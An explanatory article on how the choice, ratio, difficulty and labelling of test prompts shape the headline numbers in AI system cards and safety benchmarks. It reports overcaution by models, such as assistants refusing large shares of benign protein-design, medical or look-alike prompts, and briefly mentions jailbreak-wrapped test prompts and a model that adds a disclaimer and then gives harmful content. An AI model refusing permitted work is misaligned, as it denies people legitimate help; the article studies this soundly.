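# How the Choice of Test Prompts Can Make an AI Assistant's Safety Report Look Better

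## How a safety report gets its headline numbers

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model and what it found. Most of these models are the large language models behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some users ask for help with something dangerous, and the developer wants its assistant to withhold that help while still answering everyone else. A system card therefore reports how the assistant handled a set of test requests, or prompts, some harmful and some innocent. The results are usually summarized as one or two percentages. The headline number is the figure that comes first and that other people quote.

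That number depends on the model and on how many of the test prompts are harmful, how hard the prompts are, and which kinds of harm and which languages they cover.

System cards are long, but the part about harmful requests is short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from the risk of catastrophic misuse to the welfare of the model. The tests of harmful requests take up about six of those pages. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, so for most of the results the same company trained the model, picked the prompts, decided what counted as a good answer and published the score. A card can also change after it is published. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and logged six changes to it by the end of the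 month, including a correction to health-test scores after a misconfigured run.

### From prompt to score

To produce a safety score, evaluators first need prompts, which they can write, generate with a model, or sample from what real users type. OpenAI uses conversations that represent difficult examples from real use of its products. On its Transparency Hub, a site of plain-language summaries, Anthropic (2026) describes an election test of 600 requests that follow patterns in real use. For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user in conversation with the model under test. Anthropic's test on influence operations, or covert propaganda campaigns, uses sixteen such scenarios with ten conversations each, so one bad conversation out of the 160 lowers the model's score by more than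 half a percentage point.

Next, somebody labels the prompts. A harmful prompt is a request that the test's authors say the assistant should not fulfil as asked, and a benign prompt is one they say it should answer. Some benign prompts are look-alikes, which the authors write to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The labels follow the developer's policy, which can change. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked requests to find security holes in source code. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic began to permit them for all users. In a test that took its labels from those safeguards, the label on such a request would change from harmful to benign even though its wording stayed the same. Other requests could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and reasonable people disagree about the right answer. These ambiguous prompts also need a label to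 be counted.

The setting in which the model answers can change its score a good deal. Anthropic tests each model through the API, the direct connection that outside programmers use, with no added instructions. It also tests each model on claude.ai, its consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message) tells the model, among other things, how to handle risky topics. On the same test of harmful requests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time through the API and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai. The failure rates were 5.33% and 0.47%, so the same model weights failed about eleven times as often through the API. Neither figure reflects the extra filters and monitoring that Anthropic runs in production, and OpenAI also tests its models without system-level safeguards, so the rates describe only the model,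 which is one layer of the product people use.

A grader marks each answer. Usually the grader is another language model, because there are too many answers for people to read. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had language models check whether each output was unsafe under the relevant policy. Most of the field uses this kind of pass-or-fail mark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets, and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of answers in one of two categories. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, which a pass-or-fail score leaves out. For example, one of the GPT-5 models scored significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, but when OpenAI's researchers read the outputs, they judged the violations to be of low severity.

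Headline numbers also depend on how strict the grader is, which varies by developer. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give the injection dose a user had asked for but described how to make an injection safer. The grader flagged many responses like this for their procedural detail, even though they actively discouraged drug use. Responses about illegal substances account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on the API, where Opus 5 scored 96.34%. Whether that gap means Fable 5.1 is more dangerous depends on one's view of harm-reduction advice.

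Last comes the averaging, which sounds like the dull part. Suppose a test set has two categories of harm, one with 900 prompts and one with 100, and the model handles 99% of the large category safely and 70% of the small one. A pooled average counts every prompt equally:

(891 + 70) / 1,000 = 96.1%

A category average counts every category equally, whatever its size:

(99% + 70%) / 2 = 84.5%

The two figures differ by 11.6 points, though both are correct and come from the same thousand answers. The pooled average is the chance of a safe response to a prompt drawn at random from the test set. The category average is the chance of a safe response if one first draws a category at random and then a prompt within it. Anthropic defines its overall rate as a share of prompts, which, read literally, is a pooled average.

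Neither kind of average is the chance that something goes wrong in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not send requests in the same proportions as a test set. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. Yu and colleagues object more broadly that benchmark scores measure resistance to particular prompts but are described in language that suggests general safety. They prefer the term "observed frequency" to "probability". Margins of error do not solve this problem, because they account for chance but not for a different mix of prompts. This applies, for example, to the ± 0.73 points that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1's score on the API.

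### Why one rate is not enough

The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a response which does not facilitate the harm, whether or not that response is a refusal. OpenAI's similar "safe completion rate" is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. The name doesn't mention refusal because, with GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training its models either to comply or to refuse outright, and towards making them as helpful as the safety policy allows. For example, an assistant can give a harmless response without refusing by explaining in general terms why two chemicals are dangerous together and leaving out the quantities. Conversely, in the injection example, the model refused the explicit request, but its response still failed.

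The over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that the assistant refuses. Anthropic measures it on requests that touch sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful prompts. An answer that buries the useful part under warnings does not count as a refusal, though OpenAI separately checks whether its models add excessive or judgemental caveats.

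A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have a perfect harmless response rate of 100%, but it would be useless, and its over-refusal rate would also be 100%. A program that did whatever anyone asked would have a perfect over-refusal rate of 0%, but its harmless response rate would also be 0%. If a report included only one of these rates, one of these programs would get a perfect score.

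When a report gives a model's refusal rate on forbidden requests and its rate of helping with permitted ones, readers can check whether a model that refuses more has only become more cautious. Anthropic gave its coding agent 61 cyber-related requests that violate its policy, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each ten times. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. It also helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%, so on these prompts at least it got better at telling the two kinds apart.

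More often, stronger safeguards against harm also hinder some benign use. OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they can create friction for benign users. The claude.ai system prompt has a similar but smaller effect, raising Fable 5.1's harmless response rate by almost five points and its over-refusal rate from zero to 0.34%.

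"Looks better" can mean safer or less prone to refuse, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Through the API, Fable 5.1 looks less safe than Opus 5 but slightly less prone to refuse (0% against 0.09%). On claude.ai, it does better than Opus 5 on both.

A choice about the test set can separate the two senses in the same way. Suppose a test set has 100 clearly harmful prompts, 100 clearly benign ones and 20 ambiguous ones. The model responds harmlessly to 98 of the harmful prompts and refuses 1 of the benign ones. It refuses 5 of the ambiguous prompts and answers the other 15 in full. The test's designers must decide what to do with the 20 ambiguous prompts.

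| Treatment of the 20 ambiguous prompts | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label them harmful | 85.8% (103 of 120) | 1% (1 of 100) |
| Label them benign | 98% (98 of 100) | 5% (6 of 120) |
| Leave them out | 98% (98 of 100) | 1% (1 of 100) |

Labeling the twenty disputed prompts harmful makes the model look unsafe but willing to help, while labeling them benign makes it look safe but somewhat prone to refuse. Leaving them out makes both numbers look better, though a careful author might also do this in the belief that a test should contain only prompts with an agreed answer.

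### Effect and intent

Labelling disputed prompts is one of many decisions that go into a test. The larger ones are what ratio of harmful to benign prompts to use, how difficult to make them, which categories of harm to include and how to weight them, whether to replace a test set between one card and the next, and which benchmarks to report in the card. Most of these decisions are unavoidable. Every test set has some ratio and some level of difficulty, so choosing one is not in itself evidence against a developer.

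Arithmetic can show how much a choice of prompts changes a number. Showing that someone made the choice to make the model look better requires separate evidence of their reasons, such as an internal message or a record that the developer saw the scores before settling on the prompts.

For the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI used an adapted version of StrongReject, an academic test that wraps harmful requests in known jailbreaks, which are tricks of phrasing that get around a model's refusals. Before scoring, it removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Its stated reason was that the test had become highly saturated, with recent models scoring so close to perfect that it no longer separated them. Removing prompts that every model passes can only lower the scores. A model that fails 40 of 1,000 prompts scores 96%, but if 800 of the prompts it passes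 are removed, the same 40 failures bring its score down to 80%. The change lowered OpenAI's own scores, which is consistent with the reason it gave.

Now suppose a developer removes 30 of the 40 prompts that its model failed, which raises the score from 96% to 99%. If reviewers found that those 30 prompts were mislabelled, the new score is more accurate. But the review was still lopsided if nobody checked the 960 passes with the same care, since some of those labels may be wrong too. An honest team can easily make this mistake. The developer may instead have removed the prompts just to raise the score. A reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell which happened.

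## The ratio of harmful to benign prompts

The simplest way to score an assistant on a test set of harmful and benign prompts is accuracy, the share of prompts it handles correctly. It handles a harmful prompt correctly by responding harmlessly, and a benign one by answering it. Accuracy depends on the ratio of harmful to benign prompts in the set as well as on the model.

### How the ratio changes the score

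Let p be the harmful share of the test set, h the harmless response rate and b the over-refusal rate. Then:

accuracy = p·h + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The first term comes from the harmful prompts and the second from the benign ones. The rates h and b depend on how the model responds, but the people who build the test choose p, sometimes without giving it much thought.

Imagine two models. Model X is cautious, with a harmless response rate of 99% and an over-refusal rate of 20%. Model Y is more willing to help, with rates of 90% and 2%. On a test set that is half harmful, Y wins:

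X: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 80% = 89.5%

Y: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 98% = 94.0%

On a set that is nine-tenths harmful, X wins:

X: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.1%

Y: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 98% = 90.8%

Neither model changed its behaviour between the two tests. X is 9 points better on harmful prompts and 18 points worse on benign ones, so the two tie when harmful prompts make up two-thirds of the set (9p = 18(1 − p), where p is the harmful share). A developer who wanted X to beat Y could add harmful prompts until they exceeded that share. A developer who collected that many harmful prompts because they seemed more important would get the same result.

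Changing the ratio can reverse the ranking of two models only if one does better on harmful prompts and the other does better on benign prompts. If one model has both the higher h and the lower b, it scores higher at every ratio, and changing p only changes the size of its lead.

The ratio also sets the relative weight of h and b. At p = 2/3, the set has two harmful prompts for every benign one, so a point of h counts twice as much as a point of b. Whoever sets the ratio therefore decides how many wrongly refused requests count as much as one harmful answer, and algebra can't determine what that number should be.

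### F1 and Youden's J

Accuracy can be misleading when one kind of prompt is rare. ToxicChat is a set of 10,165 prompts from real user traffic, of which 7.3% are toxic. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of ways to train safety classifiers, notes that a program would be 92.7% accurate on this set if it called every prompt safe.

Researchers often use the F1 score instead, especially for guard models, which are separate classifiers that flag harmful prompts. To apply F1 to an assistant, they treat each refusal as a prediction that the prompt is harmful. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused. Precision is the share of refused prompts that were harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

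Recall does not depend on the ratio, but precision does. Suppose that all of model X's harmless responses to harmful prompts are refusals. With 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, X refuses 99 and 20 of them, so its precision is 99/119, or 83%. With 100 harmful and 900 benign prompts it refuses 99 and 180, and its precision falls to 99/279, or 35%. In terms of p:

F1 = 2ph / (p(1 + h) + (1 − p)b)

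On this measure X overtakes Y when the harmful share passes about 64%, close to the crossover for accuracy.

Youden's J, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests, is h − b. It equals 1 for a model that makes no errors and 0 for one that refuses harmful and benign prompts equally often. J does not depend on p, so X scores 0.79 and Y scores 0.88 on any mixed set. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses J to compare models on biology prompts. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cybersecurity requests, uses J as its main metric under the name "refusal quality", calculated as the correct compliance rate plus the correct refusal rate minus 1.

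Well-known test sets have very different ratios. XSTest pairs look-alike prompts with truly unsafe ones, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) gives its size as 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. OR-Bench has about 80,000 benign look-alikes and 655 toxic prompts. FORTRESS, which covers national security and public safety, has 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. StrongReject has 313 harmful prompts and no benign ones. The table shows how X and Y would score at each of these ratios if h and b stayed the same, though in practice they would change because some sets have harder prompts than others.

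| Test set | Harmful share | Accuracy, X and Y | F1, X and Y | J, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 0.8% | 80.2%, 97.9% | 7.5%, 41.4% | 0.79, 0.88 |
| ToxicChat | 7.3% | 81.4%, 97.4% | 43.7%, 83.6% | 0.79, 0.88 |
| XSTest | 44.4% | 88.4%, 94.4% | 88.4%, 93.5% | 0.79, 0.88 |
| FORTRESS | 50% | 89.5%, 94.0% | 90.4%, 93.8% | 0.79, 0.88 |
| StrongReject | 100% | 99.0%, 90.0% | 99.5%, 94.7% | undefined |

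F1 is more sensitive to the ratio than accuracy is. Model X handles 99% of harmful prompts safely in every row of the table, but its F1 is 7.5% at one end and 99.5% at the other.

### Test sets with only harmful prompts

When a set has no benign prompts, p is 1, so accuracy equals h and the over-refusal rate has no effect on it. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI grades disallowed content with a pass-or-fail metric called "not_unsafe", and a refusal always passes because it contains no unsafe output. On four groups of jailbreak prompts, GPT-5's reasoning model scored between 0.995 and 0.999, and its predecessor o3 scored between 0.985 and 0.995. A program that refused every message would have scored 1.000 on all four.

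Such a test is fine for checking whether a model produces forbidden content. The same card reports that GPT-5's new safety training made the models both safer and more helpful overall. But not_unsafe can also rise because a model refuses more.

A model can score well on harmful prompts while refusing many benign ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, gave ten AI agents six days each to turn the same unfinished NVIDIA model into a working assistant, with instructions that did not mention safety. On FORTRESS, which scores risk from 0 to 100 on its adversarial prompts, the model that StepFun's agent trained had the lowest risk of the ten, 17.9, compared with 48.5 for NVIDIA's own finished assistant. But the StepFun-trained model refused 22.8% of FORTRESS's benign prompts, while NVIDIA's refused 2.4%. On StrongReject, which has only harmful prompts, the StepFun-trained model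 had a perfect score of 0.0.

The unfinished model had an even lower FORTRESS risk of 9.6, which Huang and colleagues attribute to how seldom it answered coherently. They compared benign refusals for only one trained model and one reference, so the result is an example of low risk through over-refusal and does not show how common this is. However, for FORTRESS, their table of all scores lists only the risk score, and a reader who looked only at that table would pick the StepFun-trained model as the safest assistant.

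RefusalBench shows the same problem across more models. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design, changing only the target protein within each set. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. In another 15 prompts, the user openly asks for help making something more harmful, which any well-aligned model should refuse. The researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models, which gave 235 benign trials and 75 clearly dangerous ones per model.

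On Applied Scientific Intelligence's public *RefusalBench* leaderboard, nine models refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. In a report that used only those prompts, the nine would score within five percentage points of each other, but their refusal rates on the benign prompts range from 3%, for xAI's Grok 4.20, to 91%, for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

These figures describe protein-design questions, so 91% is not an estimate of Kimi's general over-refusal rate. Fifteen dangerous prompts is also a small sample, even with five trials each. The test measures the whole service a researcher reaches through a developer's API, including any filter in front of the model. All of Anthropic's refusals of the 15 prompts came from such a filter.

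The benchmark also revealed a change that a test with only harmful prompts would have missed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both refused 100% of the dual-use prompts and 100% of the clearly dangerous ones, but refusals of the benign prompts rose from 32.9% for Opus 4.5 to 76.6% for Opus 4.7. The overall refusal rate across the three versions of each task rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, which a reader might mistake for an improvement in safety, while J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

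### Whether one rate predicts the other

A single rate would be less of a problem if a model's behaviour on harmful prompts roughly predicted its behaviour on benign ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for such a link in 21 open-weight models. They collected more than 7.1 million responses to four English-language test sets and had two language models label each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

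In the paper's results, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer) was −0.032. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and gave unsafe answers to 0.30%. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata, a model for Indian languages, had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%). The paper's text gives the range of over-refusal as 0.26% to 40.70%, but its appendix lists a few models with lower rates, down to 0.04% for Mistral-7B.

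Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate link. By the usual formula, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. The sample also mixes competent models with weak ones, and models that are poor at everything will hide a trade-off that exists among the good ones. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that one cannot work out b from h and needs to measure both.

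Extra safety training often raises a model's refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist harmful requests spread over a long conversation. Its average safety score rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but over-refusal also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on XSB, another over-refusal test. So even if the two rates are uncorrelated across models, safety training can sharply increase over-refusal within each model.

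### Real rankings that depend on the ratio

Models X and Y are invented, but the crossover also occurs in published results. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-2-7B gave no unsafe answers to OR-Bench's toxic prompts and refused 10.38% of the benign ones. Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 13.79% of the toxic prompts and refused 0.04% of the benign ones. At those rates, the two models have equal accuracy when about 43% of the prompts are harmful. At XSTest's harmful share of 44%, Llama-2-7B would lead by 94.2% to 93.8%. At 38%, Mistral-7B would lead by 94.7% to 93.6%.

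Pooling all of OR-Bench's prompts would be worse because only 0.8% of them are harmful. DeepSeek-R1-7B would score 99.5% for accuracy while helping with nearly three in ten toxic requests. Al Hasan and Biswas avoid this by reporting separate rates for harmful and benign prompts.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines harmful and benign prompts in one test set. It evaluates PreSafe, a training method that gets a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. The benign prompts are 500 everyday instructions sampled from a public dataset, and the harmful ones are all 313 prompts in StrongReject, an existing benchmark. The set is therefore 38% harmful, a share determined by the choice of 500 benign prompts and the size of StrongReject. The paper then ranks the methods by F1.

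For the small open model Qwen3-8B, the results were these:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | F1 at 38% harmful | F1 at 80% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 73.6% | 11.8% | 76.5% | 83.4% |
| R2D, an earlier method | 98.5% | 71.8% | 62.9% | 91.0% |
| PreSafe | 95.5% | 10.8% | 89.8% | 96.4% |

The last column is recalculated from the refusal rates that Chen and colleagues published. At their ratio, the model does worse with R2D than with no safety training, but it does better with R2D once harmful prompts pass about 62% of the set. PreSafe stays ahead of both until the harmful share reaches about 95%, so the paper's main claim holds at almost any reasonable ratio, and only the order of the other two depends on the ratio. An everyday assistant that refuses 72% of ordinary instructions is close to useless, so the published order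 is probably the more sensible one, even though the ratio that produced it was an accident.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) compares guard models by their F1 averaged over seven test sets. F1 depends partly on precision, which varies with the ratio of harmful to benign prompts in each set, so the same guard could get a different average on sets with other ratios. Of the prompts labelled harmful that HaloGuard classified as safe, 77% were mislabelled, according to the paper. Correcting those labels would lower the share of harmful prompts and raise the guard's recall.

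Few published tests seem to vary the ratio on purpose. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) does so for models that judge whether images and text are safe. It compares scores from a single well-chosen wording of the question with scores averaged over several wordings. The original test sets were 38.1% and 43.0% unsafe, and at those ratios averaging gave the lower calibration error (the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right) in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test set. When the sets were reweighted to 5% unsafe, averaging gave the lower error in 10 combinations and the single wording in the other four. The ratio made much less difference on a second measure of error, where averaging was still better in 12 of the 14 at 5%.

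### Reporting the two rates separately

A simple solution is to publish h and b side by side and skip the combined score. Neither rate depends on p, so a reader who has both can work out accuracy or F1 at any ratio, as in the table above. Anthropic reports both rates in its system cards. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test on national-security topics, also separates its risk score for harmful content from its over-refusal score for benign prompts.

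The reply is correct but incomplete, because people want to rank models and two numbers do not always give a ranking. Al Hasan and Biswas plot the models on two axes and mark those that no other model beats on both. X and Y would both be marked, so the chart would not show which is better. People therefore tend to bring the ratio back in some other form.

F1 is one such score, and balanced accuracy, the average of h and 1 − b, is another. Whatever the make-up of the set, balanced accuracy equals the accuracy on a set that is half harmful. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Balanced accuracy and J both fix the exchange rate between the two errors at one to one, which at least makes scores from different sets comparable in this respect. A composite that puts weight w on a safety axis and the rest on a helpfulness axis, w·h + (1 − w)·(1 − b), is the accuracy formula with w in place of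 p.

The ratio can also distort comparisons between groups of people within one test set. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. If 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic and only 30% of the prompts about another are, the model refuses 66% of the prompts about the first group and 34% of those about the second, so it appears to treat the groups differently. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same toxic share. The correction was usually small, at most 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

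Even two separate rates depend on which prompts count as harmful. Weidener and colleagues calculated J twice, first counting the dual-use prompts as harmful and then the 15 clearly dangerous prompts. The score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.132 to 0.922, while the score for GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.379 to 0.064. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, so some people would call them ambiguous and would not blame a model for answering them.

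The two rates also don't measure how useful an answer was. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts but gave only a partial answer, with caveats, to another 64.3%. *CyberDualEval* therefore adds a utility score, the share of permitted requests that the model completed successfully, and a matching threat score for risky requests. A model can score low on utility because it refuses or because it tries and fails.

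Finally, h and b, like any test-set scores, are not the error rates of ordinary use. Yu and colleagues propose estimating those rates by treating benchmark results as conditional probabilities and multiplying them by estimates of how often each kind of request occurs. If 1% of a million requests on sensitive subjects are harmful, Model X would give 100 harmful responses and refuse 198,000 legitimate requests, while Model Y would give 1,000 harmful responses and refuse 19,800 legitimate requests. Choosing X over Y prevents 900 harmful responses but adds 178,200 refusals, or 198 for each harmful response prevented. Most people would probably accept that many refusals to prevent one response that helps with a nerve agent, but hardly anyone would accept them to prevent a tasteless joke.

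## The difficulty of the prompts

Reporting the harmless response rate and the over-refusal rate separately removes the effect of the ratio of harmful to benign prompts, but each rate still depends on how hard its own prompts are. In explicit harmful prompts, the user states plainly what they want, and most recent models refuse. In disguised ones, the user asks for the same help in innocent-sounding terms or within a story. Benign prompts range from ordinary requests to ones that look harmful.

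A test set's harmful prompts and harmless prompts can therefore each be easy or hard. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) treats a prompt's intent and its wording as independent, because a direct question can be harmful and an elaborate role-play can be harmless. It tests its defence against harmful output on 400 direct harmful requests, 2,000 harmful requests in adversarial framing and 210 harmless requests in the same kind of framing. Easy harmful prompts raise the harmless response rate, and easy harmless prompts lower the over-refusal rate. A test set with easy prompts of both kinds makes almost any recent model look safe and helpful.

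### Saturation

Most test sets mix easy and hard prompts, and the mix affects the score. For example, a model might fail 0.2% of explicit harmful prompts and 20% of disguised ones. If 2% of the harmful prompts are disguised, its harmless response rate is 99.4%. If half are disguised, the rate is 89.9%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader could not tell from either one that the model fails a fifth of disguised requests.

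Test sets tend to saturate over time, as StrongReject had for OpenAI's models, because models improve while the prompts stay the same and published prompts can end up in training data. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports an average score on widely used safety tests of 97.5% in one evaluation framework and at least 99% in another. On a set of 1,000 prompts, a model that scores 99.6% has four failures and one that scores 99.4% has six, so a second run could easily reverse their order.

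A prompt helps to compare models only if some pass it and others fail. Deniz and colleagues measure this with p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that handle the prompt correctly. The value is highest, at 0.25, when half the models succeed, and is zero when all succeed or all fail.

Saturation can hide large differences. On a fixed collection of safety tests, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 93.3% and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 92.2%. On new harmful prompts that Deniz and colleagues generated, the small model scored 93.8% and the large one 85.5%, which widened the gap from about one point to more than eight. The larger model often added an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content anyway.

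### Two test sets for Claude Opus 4.6

System cards seldom report the same test at two levels of difficulty, but Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 did. The baseline set had about 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 topics, which Anthropic ran in seven languages. Because recent models were handling nearly all of them correctly, Anthropic also built an experimental, harder set. It generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts for each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in all, in English only.

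Anthropic made the harmful prompts harder by rewriting them with less explicit intent, and the benign prompts harder by adding elaborate justifications and academic framing. For example, it rewrote a plain question about how unconscious bias forms so that it came from a psychology student writing a thesis.

The table gives the results for the four models in the card. The English-only baseline figures are the fairest comparison with the harder set.

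| Model | Over-refusal, baseline, all languages | Over-refusal, baseline, English | Over-refusal, harder set | Harmless responses in English, baseline and harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.37% | 0.04% | 99.11%, 99.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.22% | 0.83% | 99.48%, 99.28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 6.01% | 99.00%, 98.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 8.50% | 98.60%, 98.40% |

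On the baseline set in all languages, Sonnet 4.5 refused the fewest benign prompts, and Opus 4.6 refused more than seven times as many. On the harder set, Sonnet 4.5 refused about one prompt in twelve and Opus 4.6 about one in 2,500. In English, the order of the four models reversed between the two sets, apart from a tie for first between Sonnet and Haiku on the baseline.

Anthropic traced the change to how the models respond to long justifications. In one test prompt, a medical student describes a hospital rotation, a supervisor and an upcoming presentation, and asks which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, citing the detailed set-up as one reason for concern, while Opus 4.6 answered. Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.69% of the harder benign prompts in its default mode and 5.32% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

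No model's harmless response rate in English changed by more than 0.4 points on the supposedly harder prompts, and Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on them. Comparing its score on these prompts with its baseline across all languages, 99.64%, makes them look more difficult for the model than they were, because English was its weakest language on the baseline. It is unclear from the scores whether the models recognised the harmful intent behind the new wording or the rewriting did not hide it well enough.

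With so many prompts, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Opus 4.5's lead of 0.10 points over Opus 4.6 on the harder harmful prompts was statistically significant, but when Anthropic read the answers, it found no meaningful difference in safety.

The English figures also show how few hard prompts it takes to change which model looks less prone to refuse. Let m be the share of benign prompts that come from the harder set. The over-refusal rates of the two models are then:

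Sonnet 4.5: (1 − m) × 0.04% + m × 8.50%

Opus 4.6: (1 − m) × 0.37% + m × 0.04%

The two models' expected refusal rates are equal when m, the share of hard prompts, is about 3.8%. In a set of 1,000 benign prompts, Sonnet 4.5 would have the lower expected rate if 37 were hard, and Opus 4.6 would if 38 were. If 10% were hard, Sonnet 4.5 would refuse 0.89% of the prompts and Opus 4.6 0.34%. A developer could add that many hard prompts during a routine update without anyone regarding it as a change to the test.

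The two sets also differed in subject matter. Anthropic had just added prompts about high-yield explosives to the baseline set and had not yet written harder versions. It reports that Opus 4.6 was more cautious about explosives than about other subjects, and says that this and the restriction to English are likely reasons the model did better on the harder set. If explosives made up one-fifteenth of the baseline prompts, a refusal rate of about 5% on those prompts alone would explain the whole fall from 0.37% to 0.04%.

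Dropping one of 15 topics does not explain the rise in Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate to 8.50%, because its refusals in English averaged only 0.04% over the whole baseline set. The added justifications are the most likely cause, although the two sets also differed in whether people or models wrote the prompts. The crossover at 3.8% therefore combines a large effect of difficulty on Sonnet 4.5 with an effect on Opus 4.6 that may be mostly due to topic.

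### From ordinary instructions to look-alikes

Other researchers have built benign sets at several levels of difficulty. The easiest contain ordinary instructions, such as the 500 everyday prompts that Chen and colleagues took from a dataset called Alpaca. Before any extra safety training, the six small reasoning models they tested refused between 4.0% and 16.8% of these prompts, so even ordinary prompts can reveal that a model is badly calibrated. For a well-calibrated model, they are a weak test of over-refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses look-alikes rather than ordinary tasks to measure the downsides of safety training for users, because ordinary tasks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour.

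The best-known set of look-alikes is XSTest. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTEST*, wrote 25 safe prompts of each of ten types:

- words with a second, dangerous meaning, such as "coke"
- figures of speech, such as killing time
- violent verbs with harmless targets, such as gutting a fish
- harmless settings, such as building a weapon in a video game
- definitions of sensitive terms
- real forms of discrimination against nonsensical groups, such as white grapes
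- nonsensical discrimination against real groups
- historical events
- personal details of public figures or institutions
- personal details of fictional characters

They made the set's unsafe prompts by lightly editing the safe ones.

In 2023 these prompts were hard for some models. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright with its original system prompt, including 24 of the 25 about harmless settings, and 14% without it. GPT-4 refused 6.4%, or 16 prompts, and 13 of those asked for personal details of fictional characters. Without that type of prompt, GPT-4's rate would have been 1.3%.

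By 2024, Llama 3 70B was answering nearly all of the safe prompts. Jordan (2026) screened six commercial models in August 2026 for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of look-alikes to keep up with the models. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and about 80,000 passed. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49% of them and Claude 2.1 refused 73%, but newer models refused far fewer.

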